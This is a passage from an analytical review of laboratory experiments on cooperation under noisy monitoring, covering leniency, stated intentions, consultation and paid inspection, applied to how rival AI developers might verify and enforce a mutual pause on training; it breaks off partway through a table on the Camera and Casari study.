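Leniency helps so much at this error rate because two honest players will see at least one false alarm between them in 19% of rounds. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that two players who both use Grim with public reports keep only 37% of the gains from full cooperation. Extending their calculation gives 80% if both players wait for two bad rounds in a row before punishing, and 96% if they wait for three.

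Waiting for a third bad round before responding is risky, however. A player with a clean record who defects once gains 8 points. If the partner waits for two bad rounds, the defector loses about 17 points in expected future earnings and ends up worse off, but if the partner waits for three, the loss is only about 3. At a 10% error rate, waiting for two bad rounds instead of one recovers about two-thirds of what strict players lose to noise, and self-interested partners would still comply. Waiting for a third recovers most of the rest but gives them a reason to cheat.

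Clearer evidence can also backfire by making people less patient. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, gave both players public reports that were wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the two reports always matched if the players had made the same move, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. Using mismatches to detect cheating produced no false alarms but missed 32% of lone defections. In the other group, the errors were independent, so a mismatch did not prove that anyone had defected.

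Theory predicted more cooperation in the group that could prove a defection, but players cooperated 78% of the time there and 79% in the other group. Many players in the first group understood the proof and acted on it. Among those who had cooperated and then saw a good report about themselves and a bad one about their partner, 33% cooperated again, compared with 79% of players whose reports were ambiguous. An estimated 40% of players with the better evidence stopped cooperating for good after a mismatch, while an estimated 76% of those with the poorer evidence always cooperated.

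Players in both groups could chat for two minutes before each game, which probably made them more trusting. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that talking beforehand produced very high cooperation at the start of a game, though Bao and colleagues note that cooperation then declined substantially when monitoring was noisy. But hardly anyone used the chat to agree on what should follow a mismatch. Developers that invest in evidence strong enough to prove a violation should agree beforehand on how they will respond and how the violator can return to the pause, because proof may otherwise end cooperation that would have continued if they had remained unsure.

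### How much leniency recovered, and what accuracy was worth

In the experiment with 10% errors, players cooperated at least as much with noisy reports as with perfect ones, so they appear to have recovered the whole loss from noise. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in the published article of the same title, conclude more cautiously that changes in strategy "mitigate the effect of noise". Their caution is reasonable because no group had to stay strict under noise, so nobody observed how much cooperation would have fallen without the extra leniency. Cooperation with perfect monitoring was also low, at 46%, compared with 78% in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues among players with a similar benefit-cost ratio and no errors.

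In the 2009 experiment, leniency recovered only part of the loss caused by noise. Players at a noise level of 4 earned 15 percentage points less of the possible gains than players with no noise, though they might have lost more had they been stricter. By a rough calculation, two honest players who followed the cut-off of 15.4 exactly would keep 99% of the gains at a noise level of 1 but 81% at 4. Lowering the cut-off to 9.4 would raise that 81% to 97%. Real players did much worse because they followed their cut-offs loosely and some of their partners cheated. At a noise level of 10, leniency could not make up for the poor signal.

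Neither experiment let players choose how accurate their information would be or charged them for it, but the payoffs from 2009 suggest how much accuracy would have been worth to them. Reducing the noise level from 10 to 4 raised the average player's earnings by about 2 points a round. Reducing it from 4 to 1 added 0.7 points, and eliminating it added another 0.6. The largest gain came from the first reduction, which cut the chance of misjudging a partner only from 45% to 39% but made it low enough for self-interested players to sustain cooperation. A developer with very poor monitoring may therefore gain more from a small improvement than one with decent monitoring would gain from perfecting it.

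## How hard and how quickly to respond to a bad signal

A developer that wants to be lenient needs to know how many bad reports it can overlook before its rival gains by cheating. For a simple family of strategies called generous tit-for-tat, a short formula gives the answer.

A player using generous tit-for-tat looks only at the latest signal about its partner. It cooperates with a certain probability after a good signal and with a lower probability after a bad one. The difference between these probabilities is w. Strict tit-for-tat has a w of 1, because the player always cooperates after a good signal and never after a bad one. A player that ignores the signals has a w of 0. A player that always cooperates after a good signal and overlooks 70% of bad ones has a w of 0.3.

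### How much leniency a player can afford

Suppose A plays generous tit-for-tat and B is deciding whether to cheat. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by c, and A's cooperation raises it by b. After each round, the game continues with probability d. Each signal A receives is correct with probability p, whether B cooperated or cheated.

By cheating, B saves c now. A would have received a good signal with probability p, but now receives one with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a good signal falls by 2p − 1. The chance that A cooperates in the next round therefore falls by w(2p − 1). That cooperation is worth b and the next round takes place with probability d, so B expects to lose b × d × w × (2p − 1). There are no later losses to add, because A's moves after that depend only on newer signals. Cheating does not pay if B expects to lose at least as much as it saves, which means:

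w ≥ c / (b d (2p − 1))

The table applies this formula with c set to 15% of b and d set to 0.9. The last column shows how often two players would cooperate in a long game if both used the smallest sufficient w and always cooperated after a good signal.

| Accuracy of each signal | Smallest w that deters cheating | Share of bad signals A can overlook | Cooperation between two such players |
|---|---|---|---|
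| 60% | 0.83 | 17% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 58% | 85.0% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 72% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 0.21 | 79% | 97.5% |
| 100% | 0.17 | 83% | 100% |

The less accurate the monitoring, the more harshly A must respond to a bad signal to deter cheating. This hurts an honest partner, because less accurate monitoring also produces more false alarms. At 60% accuracy, A receives a false alarm in 40% of the rounds in which B cooperates and has to punish 83% of bad signals, so B is punished after a third of its honest moves. At 90% accuracy, B is punished after only 2% of its honest moves. Below about 58% accuracy, w would have to exceed 1, so no response based only on the latest signal can deter cheating.

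The same formula applies to execution errors if p is the chance that a move comes out as intended. With the error rate of 1/8 in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, w must be at least 0.38 at a benefit-cost ratio of 4. At a ratio of 1.5, w would have to be slightly more than 1, so even strict tit-for-tat cannot deter cheating. This helps explain why the lenient strategies that did well at a ratio of 4 did so badly at 1.5.

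A developer's monitor will usually have different rates of false alarms and missed violations, in which case 1 minus the sum of the two rates replaces 2p − 1. The training detector that Rahman and Tajdari tested had measured rates of 3.1% for false alarms and 1.1% for missed violations. If each stretch of chip activity counts as one report, the smallest sufficient w is 0.17. With the very strong standard of proof in the earlier illustration (0.1% and 14.2%), it rises only to 0.19, but the chance of retaliating after an honest stretch falls from about 5 in 1,000 to 0.2 in 1,000. If the rival responds to incentives, a developer in this position would do better to demand strong evidence and respond slightly more firmly when it gets it.

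A developer can make a smaller response every time instead of a full response at random. If the harms and benefits of resuming work rise in proportion to the amount resumed, resuming a fifth of the suspended work after every bad report deters cheating just as effectively as resuming all of it after a randomly chosen one in five. The smaller response is also easier for a rival to predict and for both sides to reverse.

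A response can also be too harsh. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) proves that two players using generous tit-for-tat are in equilibrium only if w exactly equals the minimum. If A's w is higher, B does best by cooperating in every round, even after a bad signal about A, because retaliating would probably provoke further retaliation from A, and so B's threat to retaliate is no longer credible.

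All of this assumes that errors are independent from one round to the next. They aren't independent if a monitor keeps mistaking the same permitted work for a violation.

### Players did not respond more harshly to poorer signals

Kayaba and colleagues tested whether people adjust their retaliation in this way. They recruited 224 students at the University of Tokyo. Signals about a partner's moves were correct 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Monitoring was private. Each student played five games, each with a 29/30 chance of continuing after every round. A student who cooperated lost 10 points and gave the partner 55.

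With these payoffs, the formula gives a w of 0.235 at 90% accuracy and 0.47 at 70%, so the students should have responded twice as strongly to the less accurate signals. The table shows how strongly they responded.

| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
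| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Gap between good and bad signals (w) | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| w required by the formula | 0.235 | 0.470 |

Measured by w, students with poorer signals did not retaliate more than those with better signals. They retaliated far less than the formula requires, while students with better signals retaliated somewhat more. Against a partner who behaved like the average student, cheating once at 70% accuracy would have saved a student 10 points and lost them about 6 in the next round. At 90% accuracy, the loss would have been about 16.

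The students with poorer signals were not more cooperative, however. They defected more often after bad signals than the other group, but they also defected after more than a quarter of good signals. Defection deters cheating only if it depends on what the partner appears to have done, and much of theirs did not. If both players had always cooperated after a good signal and used exactly the required w, they would have cooperated in about 97% of rounds at the higher accuracy and 83% at the lower. A developer that wants its retaliation to deter a rival should therefore keep to the pause after good reports. If it hedges by doing some forbidden work even then, its rival has less to gain from complying.

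Few individual students followed the theory either. Kayaba and colleagues estimated the students' strategies from a list that included many versions of generous tit-for-tat. In both groups, more than half of the students used a version that responded to signals, but only 13% of all students at the higher accuracy and 5% at the lower used roughly the required w. The median w among generous tit-for-tat players, including those who ignored the signals, was 0.25 in both groups.

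At 70% accuracy, always defecting would have been profitable against the average student, but only an estimated 4.5% of students did it. Excessive leniency may therefore have harmed the students less than it would harm a developer whose rival had worked out that defecting was profitable.

Earlier versions of this research made a stronger claim. In *Behavioral Approach to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama (2013) reported that subjects "retaliate more severely when monitoring is more accurate". They suggested that people feel more resentment after a bad signal when they have reason to believe it. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama also reported more retaliation at high accuracy in a 2017 draft of the later paper and in their 2018 working paper, as revised in February 2019. Both compared signals that were correct 90% of the time with signals that were correct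 60% of the time. Their published article (2020) claims only that subjects with low accuracy "do not tend to retaliate more".

The final version also uses new data, collected in October 2018 and June 2019, with 70% as the lower accuracy. In those data, w was still slightly smaller at the lower accuracy, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the data are averaged. The difference is 0.075 if every choice counts equally (p = 0.023) and 0.050 if every student does (p = 0.079). There is therefore good evidence that people do not retaliate more when signals are poor, but weaker evidence that they retaliate less.

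If developers behave like these students, they will be too forgiving while verification is weak, and a rival that notices could gain by cheating. They might also become quicker to retaliate once verification improves, although they could then be more lenient without making cheating worthwhile. Similarly, Fudenberg and colleagues found the least leniency when there were no errors, and many players in Bao and colleagues' experiment stopped cooperating for good after receiving proof of a defection. Even so, cooperation in Kayaba and colleagues' experiment was 25 percentage points higher with the better signals, so any overreaction did not cancel out the benefit of accuracy.

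### Waiting for more signals before responding

A player can wait and collect several signals rather than respond harshly to one poor one. Suppose both players in the first example can change course only every third round and judge each other by the majority of three signals. If each signal is 60% accurate, the majority is correct 65% of the time. The w needed to deter cheating falls from 0.83 to 0.70, even though a cheat now has three rounds to profit. If each signal is 90% accurate, the required w rises slightly, from 0.21 to 0.22. Waiting still reduces false alarms at 90% accuracy, but it no longer lets the players overlook a larger share of them.

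Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo studied this trade-off in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (2019). Pairs of subjects at Tilburg University played firms that each chose to produce three or four units. Producing three counted as cooperation because it kept the price up for both firms. Players couldn't see each other's output, only the market price, which averaged 6 if both cooperated, 5 if one defected and 4 if both did. In 44% of periods, random shocks moved the price by at least 1, enough to make a cooperating partner look like a defector.

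Each choice lasted for one, two or three periods, depending on the group, and players saw the price for every period before choosing again. The researchers set the payoffs so that, in theory, self-interested players could sustain cooperation only when choices lasted for two periods. Players who had to respond to a single period's noisy price would punish too many innocent partners, while three-period choices would let a cheat profit for too long before anyone could respond.

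Without communication, cooperation was between 23% and 28% in all three groups, and the length of the wait made no significant difference. Bigoni and colleagues then ran new sessions in which partners could chat for two minutes before each game.

| With chat | One period | Two periods | Three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all periods | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Average length of initial cooperation, in periods | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
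| Chats that mentioned leniency | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Chats that included a threat | 39.9% | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Initial cooperation lasted about twice as long in the two-period group as in the others, partly because games in that group ran longer by chance. After adjusting for game length, Bigoni and colleagues found significantly more cooperation overall in the two-period group. But after the adjustment, initial cooperation did not last significantly longer than in the one-period group, and there was only weak evidence that it lasted longer than in the three-period group. The experiment therefore offers only modest support for an intermediate wait. Chatting had a much larger effect, roughly tripling cooperation in every group.

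The conversations suggest that players understood the problem. Those who had to decide after every price discussed leniency most often. One proposed treating a single unexpected price as chance, but responding to two in a row by producing four units for three periods before returning to three units. Pairs who discussed leniency also cooperated for longer at the start in the one-period and two-period groups, but not in the three-period group. This fits the idea that patience helps only when players would otherwise react too soon, although pairs who discussed leniency may have been more cooperative to begin with.

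In the experiment, neither player could change course during the wait, but developers could. If A promises to collect three reports before responding, B can cheat in the meantime, and Bigoni and colleagues note that such a delay strengthens the incentive to cheat. A long wait is therefore safer when B cannot finish anything valuable before it ends, or when A can respond early to unusually strong evidence.

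### When leniency left defectors in place

If a pause involves many developers, they can punish a defector by excluding it as well as by defecting in return. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues studied both kinds of punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (2022). They put 384 students in Singapore into groups of 12, and each student played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone they were linked to for at least 25 rounds. Players had to make the same move towards all their partners, so retaliating against one defector also hurt every cooperative partner, while cutting a link affected only the defector.

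In half of the groups, the computer reversed each move with 15% probability, following Fudenberg and colleagues. The other groups had no errors. Gallo and colleagues also varied how often players could change their links. In slow groups, 9% of pairs could do so in each round, compared with 50% in fast groups. Before deciding, players saw the other person's last five moves.

Errors reduced cooperation in both settings. The share of possible pairs that were linked and in which both players meant to cooperate fell from 25.5% to 14.4% in the slow groups and from 28.5% to 19.8% in the fast ones. In the slow groups with errors, players lost points on average, so they would have done better with no links.

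In the fast groups, errors also made players more reluctant to cut ties with apparent defectors. If a neighbour had cooperated at most once in five rounds, the odds that a player would cut the link were about 60% lower with errors than without. Players were also more willing to propose new links to people with such records. As a result, cooperators had more trouble forming groups that left defectors out. Gallo and colleagues measured whether people who had cooperated in the first round were linked to each other more than chance would predict, using an index where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means they were linked only to each other. The index fell from 0.12 without errors to about 0 with them.

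Leniency was probably only one reason for the drop in cooperation. In the slow groups, errors did not significantly change players' willingness to cut links, yet cooperation fell at least as much as in the fast groups. Players in the slow groups had few chances to leave a bad partner, so those who gave someone the benefit of the doubt could be stuck with them for many rounds. In both settings, errors also made players less likely to defect in response to their neighbours' defections. Some players also used the errors as cover for defecting on purpose. Among players who had cooperated in at least four of the last five rounds, the chance of a deliberate defection rose from 16% to 30% in the fast groups and from 14% to 33% in the slow ones.

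Players often gave their partners a benefit of the doubt that was hard to justify. At a 15% error rate, someone who meant to cooperate in all five rounds would have a record of at most one cooperative move about 0.2% of the time, compared with 84% for someone who meant to defect in all five. A few of the apparent defectors may have been cooperators retaliating against somebody else, but computer errors alone could hardly explain records that bad. Overlooking one bad signal can be sensible at this error rate, but after four or five in a row, noise is no longer a good reason to keep the partner.

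## Experiments in which intentions were revealed or explained

A restarted training job at B can look the same from outside whether a faulty scheduler caused it or B's managers ordered it. Retaliating in the first case punishes a rival that was trying to comply, while overlooking the restart in the second invites the managers to do it again. To tell the cases apart, a developer can inspect how its rival made the decision or ask the rival why the job restarted.

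### When players could see intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested what a perfect inspection would achieve. They used Fudenberg and colleagues' game with an error rate of 1/8, but after each round they also showed players the move their partner had intended. In theory, self-interested players who see intentions can ignore accidents and cooperate as fully as if there were none. At a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5, cooperation is an equilibrium only if players can see intentions.

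| | Intentions hidden | Intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.5: cooperation in all rounds | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| Ratio 1.5: cooperation in the first round | 54% | 75% | 73% |
| Ratio 1.5: estimated share of constant defectors | 29% | 18% | 18% |
| Ratio 4: cooperation in all rounds | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Ratio 4: cooperation in the first round | 76% | 86% | 83% |
| Ratio 4: estimated share of constant defectors | 23% | 10% | 7% |

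At both ratios, players who saw intentions cooperated significantly more over all rounds than players who did not, and about as much as players in a game without errors. The groups that saw intentions were small (44 and 40 people), and most of the comparison data came from the earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to see intentions.

Constant defection also did worse relative to other strategies when players could see intentions. At a ratio of 1.5, it was no longer the highest-scoring strategy. It scored 4.1 points a game, while a version of tit-for-tat that copied the partner's intended move scored 5.5. At a ratio of 4, constant defectors were about 9 points behind the best strategy when intentions were hidden and about 19 points behind when they were visible.

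Seeing intentions raised cooperation more at a ratio of 1.5 than at a ratio of 4, but players gained less from it. Based on the cooperation rates, the average player gained about 0.2 points a round at a ratio of 1.5 and 0.7 at a ratio of 4. Halving the error rate had gained players about 1.3 points at a ratio of 4. Knowing that a defection was accidental prevents a feud but doesn't undo the harm from the defection itself.

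Most players responded to what their partner intended. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, the player's next decision matched the intention 82% of the time. An estimated 55% of players at a ratio of 1.5 and 52% at a ratio of 4 used strategies that responded only to intentions. Most of the others who ignored accidents did so because they always cooperated or always defected. At a ratio of 4, players were somewhat less lenient than when intentions were hidden (55% versus 66%), since they no longer had to guess whether a defection was an accident.

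At a ratio of 1.5, an estimated 15% of players still treated accidental defections like deliberate ones, and punished their partner after two rounds in a row with a defection. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner. A developer afraid of falling behind could react the same way, because an accidental training run can give its rival as good a model as a deliberate one.

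These results probably show the most that verifying intent could achieve. The computer revealed every intention for free and with certainty, whereas an evaluator inside a company would have to infer intent from orders, job logs and interviews. Players also couldn't change the accident rate, but a developer can, and it has less reason to prevent accidents if its rivals excuse all of them. Its managers could let forbidden runs happen by leaving a scheduler badly configured, without ordering any themselves.

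People seem to judge a known risk more harshly than a slip. In a follow-up survey of 96 people, Rand and colleagues described the same random process in two ways and asked how intentional a bad outcome was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.27 when they described the process as an error in carrying out a choice, and 3.33 when they described it as a lottery the player had chosen. An inspection after a violation should therefore establish what B did to prevent it as well as what B ordered.

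### When players could only say what they intended

Asking is easier than inspecting, but the answer may be a lie. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *I’m just a soul whose intentions are good*, with 312 people at the University of Nottingham. The game again had an error rate of 1/8 and a continuation probability of 7/8, with benefit-cost ratios of 1.5 and 2. In half of the groups, players had to send a message with each move saying which move they had chosen. The message always arrived correctly, but players could lie, and their partners never learned which move they had really chosen.

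| | Ratio 1.5, no messages | Ratio 1.5, messages | Ratio 2, no messages | Ratio 2, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Messages significantly increased cooperation at a ratio of 2. At 1.5 they seem to have reduced it, although the fall was only marginally significant in the first round and not significant overall. By contrast, cooperation at 1.5 increased greatly when players could see real intentions. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim to have meant well is not credible when the speaker has little to gain from cooperating.

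Messages matched the sender's real choice 68% of the time at a ratio of 1.5 and 78% at a ratio of 2. But the messages that matter most for a pause are those from players who appeared to have defected and claimed they had meant to cooperate. Only 8% of these claims were true at a ratio of 1.5, and 24% at a ratio of 2. Players who defected on purpose lied about it roughly 40% of the time, and they far outnumbered cooperators whose moves had gone wrong.

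The claims were still somewhat informative. By a rough calculation from the reported rates, about 10% of apparent defections at a ratio of 2 were accidents, and a claim of innocence roughly doubled the chance that the defection was accidental. At a ratio of 1.5, a claim raised that chance from about 3% to 8%.

Partners were readier to believe a first excuse than a second. The table shows how often they responded by cooperating honestly.

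| What the partner appeared to do in the last two rounds | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected but claimed to have cooperated | 31% | 52% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 14% | 29% |
| Defected twice, claiming both times to have cooperated | 7% | 16% |

Overall, when a partner's last message conflicted with their last move, players' next decisions matched the message 34% of the time, compared with 82% for intentions that the computer had verified.

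Arechar and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used and simulated what each would earn. The strategies mispredicted more than a quarter of choices, so the simulation gives only a rough indication of how well lying paid.

| Strategy | Share at ratio 1.5 | Points per round | Share at ratio 2 | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect, always claim to have cooperated | 20% | 0.49 | 6% | 1.09 |
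| Always defect and admit it | 41% | 0.30 | 22% | 0.68 |
| Cooperate, accept one excuse but not two in a row, and punish admitted defections at once | 18% | 0.19 | 30% | 1.14 |

At a ratio of 1.5, a player who always lied earned more than anyone else. At a ratio of 2, a defector who lied earned almost as much as a cooperator. Messages worked there largely because so few people lied in them, perhaps because they disliked lying or had not discovered that it paid. A developer that had already decided to break a pause would have a strong reason to lie about it.

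Unlike someone giving a real explanation, players chose their messages together with their moves, before they knew whether the computer had caused an accident. They could not describe what had gone wrong or answer questions, and nobody could later catch them in a lie. A developer can give a much more detailed explanation, which is more informative if true and easier to disprove if false.

### One conversation or many

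Dvorak and Fehrler assigned 458 participants at the University of Konstanz to groups with no chat, a two-minute free-form chat before each game, or the same opening chat plus 40 seconds of chat before every later round. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Each move produced a signal that was randomly wrong 10% of the time, and this signal determined the partner's points. Players with perfect monitoring also saw the true moves, while those with public or private monitoring saw only signals. The figures below come from the 2018 working paper.

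| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation, no chat | 38% | 28% | 43% |
| First-round cooperation, opening chat only | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| First-round cooperation, chat before every round | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Fall in cooperation by round 11, opening chat only (percentage points) | 10 | 31 | 35 |
| Fall in cooperation by round 11, chat before every round (percentage points) | None | 8 | Less than 1 |

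The first three rows cover the last three games, and the other rows cover all seven. One conversation was enough to start cooperation under every kind of monitoring. With perfect monitoring, it was also nearly enough to sustain it, but with noisy signals, cooperation declined much less if players could keep talking. In the last three games alone, the evidence that repeated conversations slowed this decline was weaker (p = 0.18 with public monitoring and 0.08 with private). Dvorak and Fehrler's published article also concludes that repeated communication matters most when monitoring is imperfect.

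When players could not chat, those who saw their partners' true moves cooperated no more than those who saw only noisy signals. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which seeing intentions helped. The payoffs may explain the difference. In Konstanz, a player who cooperated with a defector could expect only 3 points, compared with 19 if both defected, so cooperating first was very risky. Accurate information about a rival may help little until each side has some reason to expect the other to cooperate.

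Repeated chats also made players more patient. After cooperating and receiving a bad signal about their partner, players with public monitoring cooperated again 43% of the time without chat, 68% with an opening chat and 79% with repeated chats. With private monitoring, the figures were 43%, 59% and 73%. Players who had defected and then received another bad signal returned to cooperation about a third of the time with repeated chats, compared with 14% (public) and 7% (private) with only an opening chat.

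Few pairs used the opening chat to plan for bad signals. After the first bad signal, players with repeated chats exchanged more information about signals and payoffs, expressed disappointment and sometimes accused their partner of cheating. They did not talk more about punishment. With private monitoring, they told their partner about a bad signal only 45% of the time.

Players' claims of innocence were much more reliable than in Nottingham. After a bad signal, players' claims to have cooperated were true 75% of the time with private monitoring and 84% with public monitoring. This is probably mainly because nearly everyone was cooperating, so few cheats could make false claims.

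It is less clear whether exchanging information sustained cooperation. Much of the chat was small talk, and in later rounds messages containing information about the game did not significantly predict cooperation. The students may have cooperated because they had come to trust the people they chatted with, and a formal exchange between two companies' lawyers might not build such trust.

Other experiments suggest that sharing evidence can help even when the gains from cooperation are small. In *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring*, letting players report their private signals increased cooperation when the return to cooperation was low, but not significantly when it was high. In *Private Monitoring Revisited*, players cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when the benefit-cost ratio was low. The pattern in Nottingham was the opposite, possibly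 because players there reported their own intentions, which gave a cheater more reason to lie.

### Consulting a rival before retaliating

A developer could include this kind of conversation in its response rule. After a bad report, A would tell B what the monitor had found and ask for an explanation before resuming any work. This is particularly useful after a false alarm, because B may not otherwise know that A suspects it. But a guilty B would also get a chance to invent an excuse, and would learn something about how A detected the violation.

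How much A should believe an explanation depends on how common cheating is and how easily a cheater can pass off a false excuse. Suppose B complies with probability q, the monitor is wrong with probability e whether B complies or not, and a B that complied can always give an explanation that survives A's checks. If B cheated, it gives one with probability s. After hearing an explanation that survives, the chance that B complied is:

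qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)s)

The table applies this formula to a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Chance that B complies (q) | Every false excuse survives (s = 100%) | 40% of cheats give an excuse that survives | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 80% | 31% | 53% | 82% |
| 95% | 68% | 84% | 95% |

If every cheat can give a convincing excuse, A learns nothing by asking. The 40% column roughly matches how often defectors lied in Nottingham, but a developer should not count on a rival to confess. It can lower s more reliably by having someone check the rival's explanation. If the rival claims that a particular scheduler restarted a particular job, an inspector knows what to look for, so asking first can also make the inspection cheaper.

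When A has good reason to think that B is complying, as in the bottom row, an explanation may be enough to justify staying paused after one report. When B gains little from the pause, cheating is more likely and a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence of compliance, so A should rely on one only if A can verify it.

Consultation also takes time. In the laboratory nothing else happened while players talked, but B could continue a forbidden run while it prepared its answer. A could therefore set a short deadline and ask B to stop the disputed job until someone has checked it. If B gives a second unverified excuse, A has good reason to be less patient, as most players were. But an honest B would also have to repeat its explanation if the monitor kept mistaking the same permitted work for training, so A should seek an inspection after the second report before it retaliates.

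Players in Nottingham unintentionally rewarded lying, because they were more likely to keep cooperating when a partner claimed a defection was an accident than when the partner admitted choosing it. Two developers could reverse this incentive by agreeing in advance to respond more mildly to a violation that a developer promptly admits than to one that it denies and an inspector later confirms.

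## Experiments in which inspection or punishment had a price

The players in the experiments above never paid for their information, and most could punish a partner only by defecting. An AI developer would have to pay for sensors and inspectors, and would also lose something by retaliating. Other experiments charged players for information, punishment or both, so they can test whether people buy better evidence and whether that evidence is worth the price.

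### Paying to check on a partner

*Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017) used a game in which one player, the trustor, decides whether to trust another, the trustee. Each pair played 12 rounds. If the trustor did not trust, both players received 15 tokens. A trusted trustee could honour the trust, which gave the trustor 30 tokens and the trustee 25, or cheat, which gave the trustor 5 and the trustee 50. Most of the figures here come from Goeschl and Jarke (2014), a working paper of the same title with data from 152 students in Heidelberg.

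Some trustors always saw what the trustee had done. Others saw it only if they chose to inspect, which was free in one group and cost 5 tokens in another, a third of what a trustor gained when the trustee honoured their trust. Inspections were always accurate, and trustees never learned whether they had been inspected.

| | Always visible | Free inspection | Inspection costs 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
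| Rounds in which the trustor trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Trusting moves that the trustor inspected | Automatic | 100% | 46.9% |
| Joint earnings per round, after inspection costs | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| Trustor's share of earnings, rounds 1–6 | 49.8% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Trustor's share of earnings, rounds 7–12 | 44.7% | 44.8% | 39.0% |

Trustors who had to pay for information bought less than half of what was available, but neither trust nor joint earnings differed significantly between the groups. The published article adds a second positive price and reports that trustors left most of their trusting moves unchecked when inspection cost anything. Pairs in another group, which could never inspect, still achieved almost half of the possible gains.

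However, joint earnings in this game don't reflect the harm from cheating, because a pair received 55 tokens whether or not the trustee cheated. Cheating only moved 25 tokens from the trustor to the trustee. The harm therefore appears in the trustors' share, which fell most in the second half of the game when inspection was expensive. In a prisoner's dilemma, and probably in a pause, a violation also reduces the total.

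Most trustors who had to pay for inspections inspected in the first round, but from the sixth round onwards they left most trusting moves unchecked. They cut back only after seeing the trustee behave well. Inspecting early makes sense because a trustor who exposes a habitual cheat can take 15 tokens instead of 5 in every later round. Exposing a cheat in round 1 gains the trustor up to 110 tokens, so a 5-token inspection is worthwhile if the chance of exposing one is above about 5%. In round 11 the gain is only 10 tokens, so the chance must be above 50%.

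This calculation leaves out deterrence, and trustees responded to the risk of inspection. When inspection cost 5 tokens, trustees who cheated estimated the chance of inspection at 47% on average, while those who honoured the trust estimated it at 68%. A developer that relaxes its inspections after a few months without finding a violation should therefore expect a rival to notice. It could preserve some deterrence by making the remaining inspections hard to predict.

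### Paying for accuracy before punishing

The best later experiment, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni's *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (2019), let people buy accuracy in steps. It put 240 people in Hamburg into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Each player could contribute up to 20 units to a common fund. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each member, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. Players then saw a report of what each of the others had contributed and could pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three from its target.

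The reports were right half the time. Before each round, a player could raise the reports' accuracy to 75% by buying one unit of monitoring, or to 100% by buying two. A unit cost 0.2 in some groups and 1 in others. In half the groups, everyone saw who had bought monitoring before deciding what to contribute.

| | Price 0.2, purchases hidden | Price 0.2, purchases visible | Price 1, purchases hidden | Price 1, purchases visible |
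|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average units bought (maximum 2) | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Average contribution (maximum 20) | 14.7 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 9.4 |

People bought about half as much accuracy at the higher price. Nearly all of them bought either full accuracy or none. Those who bought none had poor evidence and seldom punished anyone, though no rule required them to be lenient.

Nicklisch and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy should be worth to someone who punishes only to deter. Suppose this player wants one selfish member to contribute all 20 units, and the member does so. Because of false reports, the player will still spend an average of 2.1 units a round on punishment when reports are 50% accurate, 0.7 at 75% and nothing at 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% therefore saves 1.4 units a round, and raising it to 100% saves another 0.7. If each step costs 1 unit, only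 the first is worth buying, but hardly anyone stopped there. Nicklisch and colleagues infer that people also wanted to avoid punishing the wrong person, regardless of how much it saved them.

The wrongly punished player gains even more from accurate reports, because punishment costs the target three times what it costs the punisher. In the same example, with perfect reports the punisher saves 2.1 units a round and the honest target saves 6.3. A developer that intends to keep a pause therefore has a selfish reason to help pay for its rival to monitor it.

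A lower price for monitoring raised contributions significantly only when purchases were visible. In those groups, players contributed about 1.4 units more for each additional unit of monitoring that the others had bought on average, so the purchase seems to have served as a warning. By a rough calculation, the average player in the visible groups earned 3.8 units a round more at the low price than at the high one, with 0.2 of that coming from lower spending on monitoring and the rest from higher contributions. Nicklisch and colleagues conclude that monitoring followed by punishment substantially improved efficiency, but every group could buy monitoring, so the experiment cannot show how groups without that option would have fared.

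### When paid information did not help

In an indefinitely repeated game with changing partners, paid information brought no benefit. Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, put 120 students into anonymous groups of four and randomly paired the members of each group in every round. One member of each pair could give up 6 points to give the other 12. The table shows how groups did without monitoring, when the giver could pay 1 point to see the other player's recent record, and when the receiver could pay 1 point to report the giver's move to future partners.

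| | No monitoring | Pay to see a record | Pay to report a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often players paid | – | 12.1% | 24.5% |
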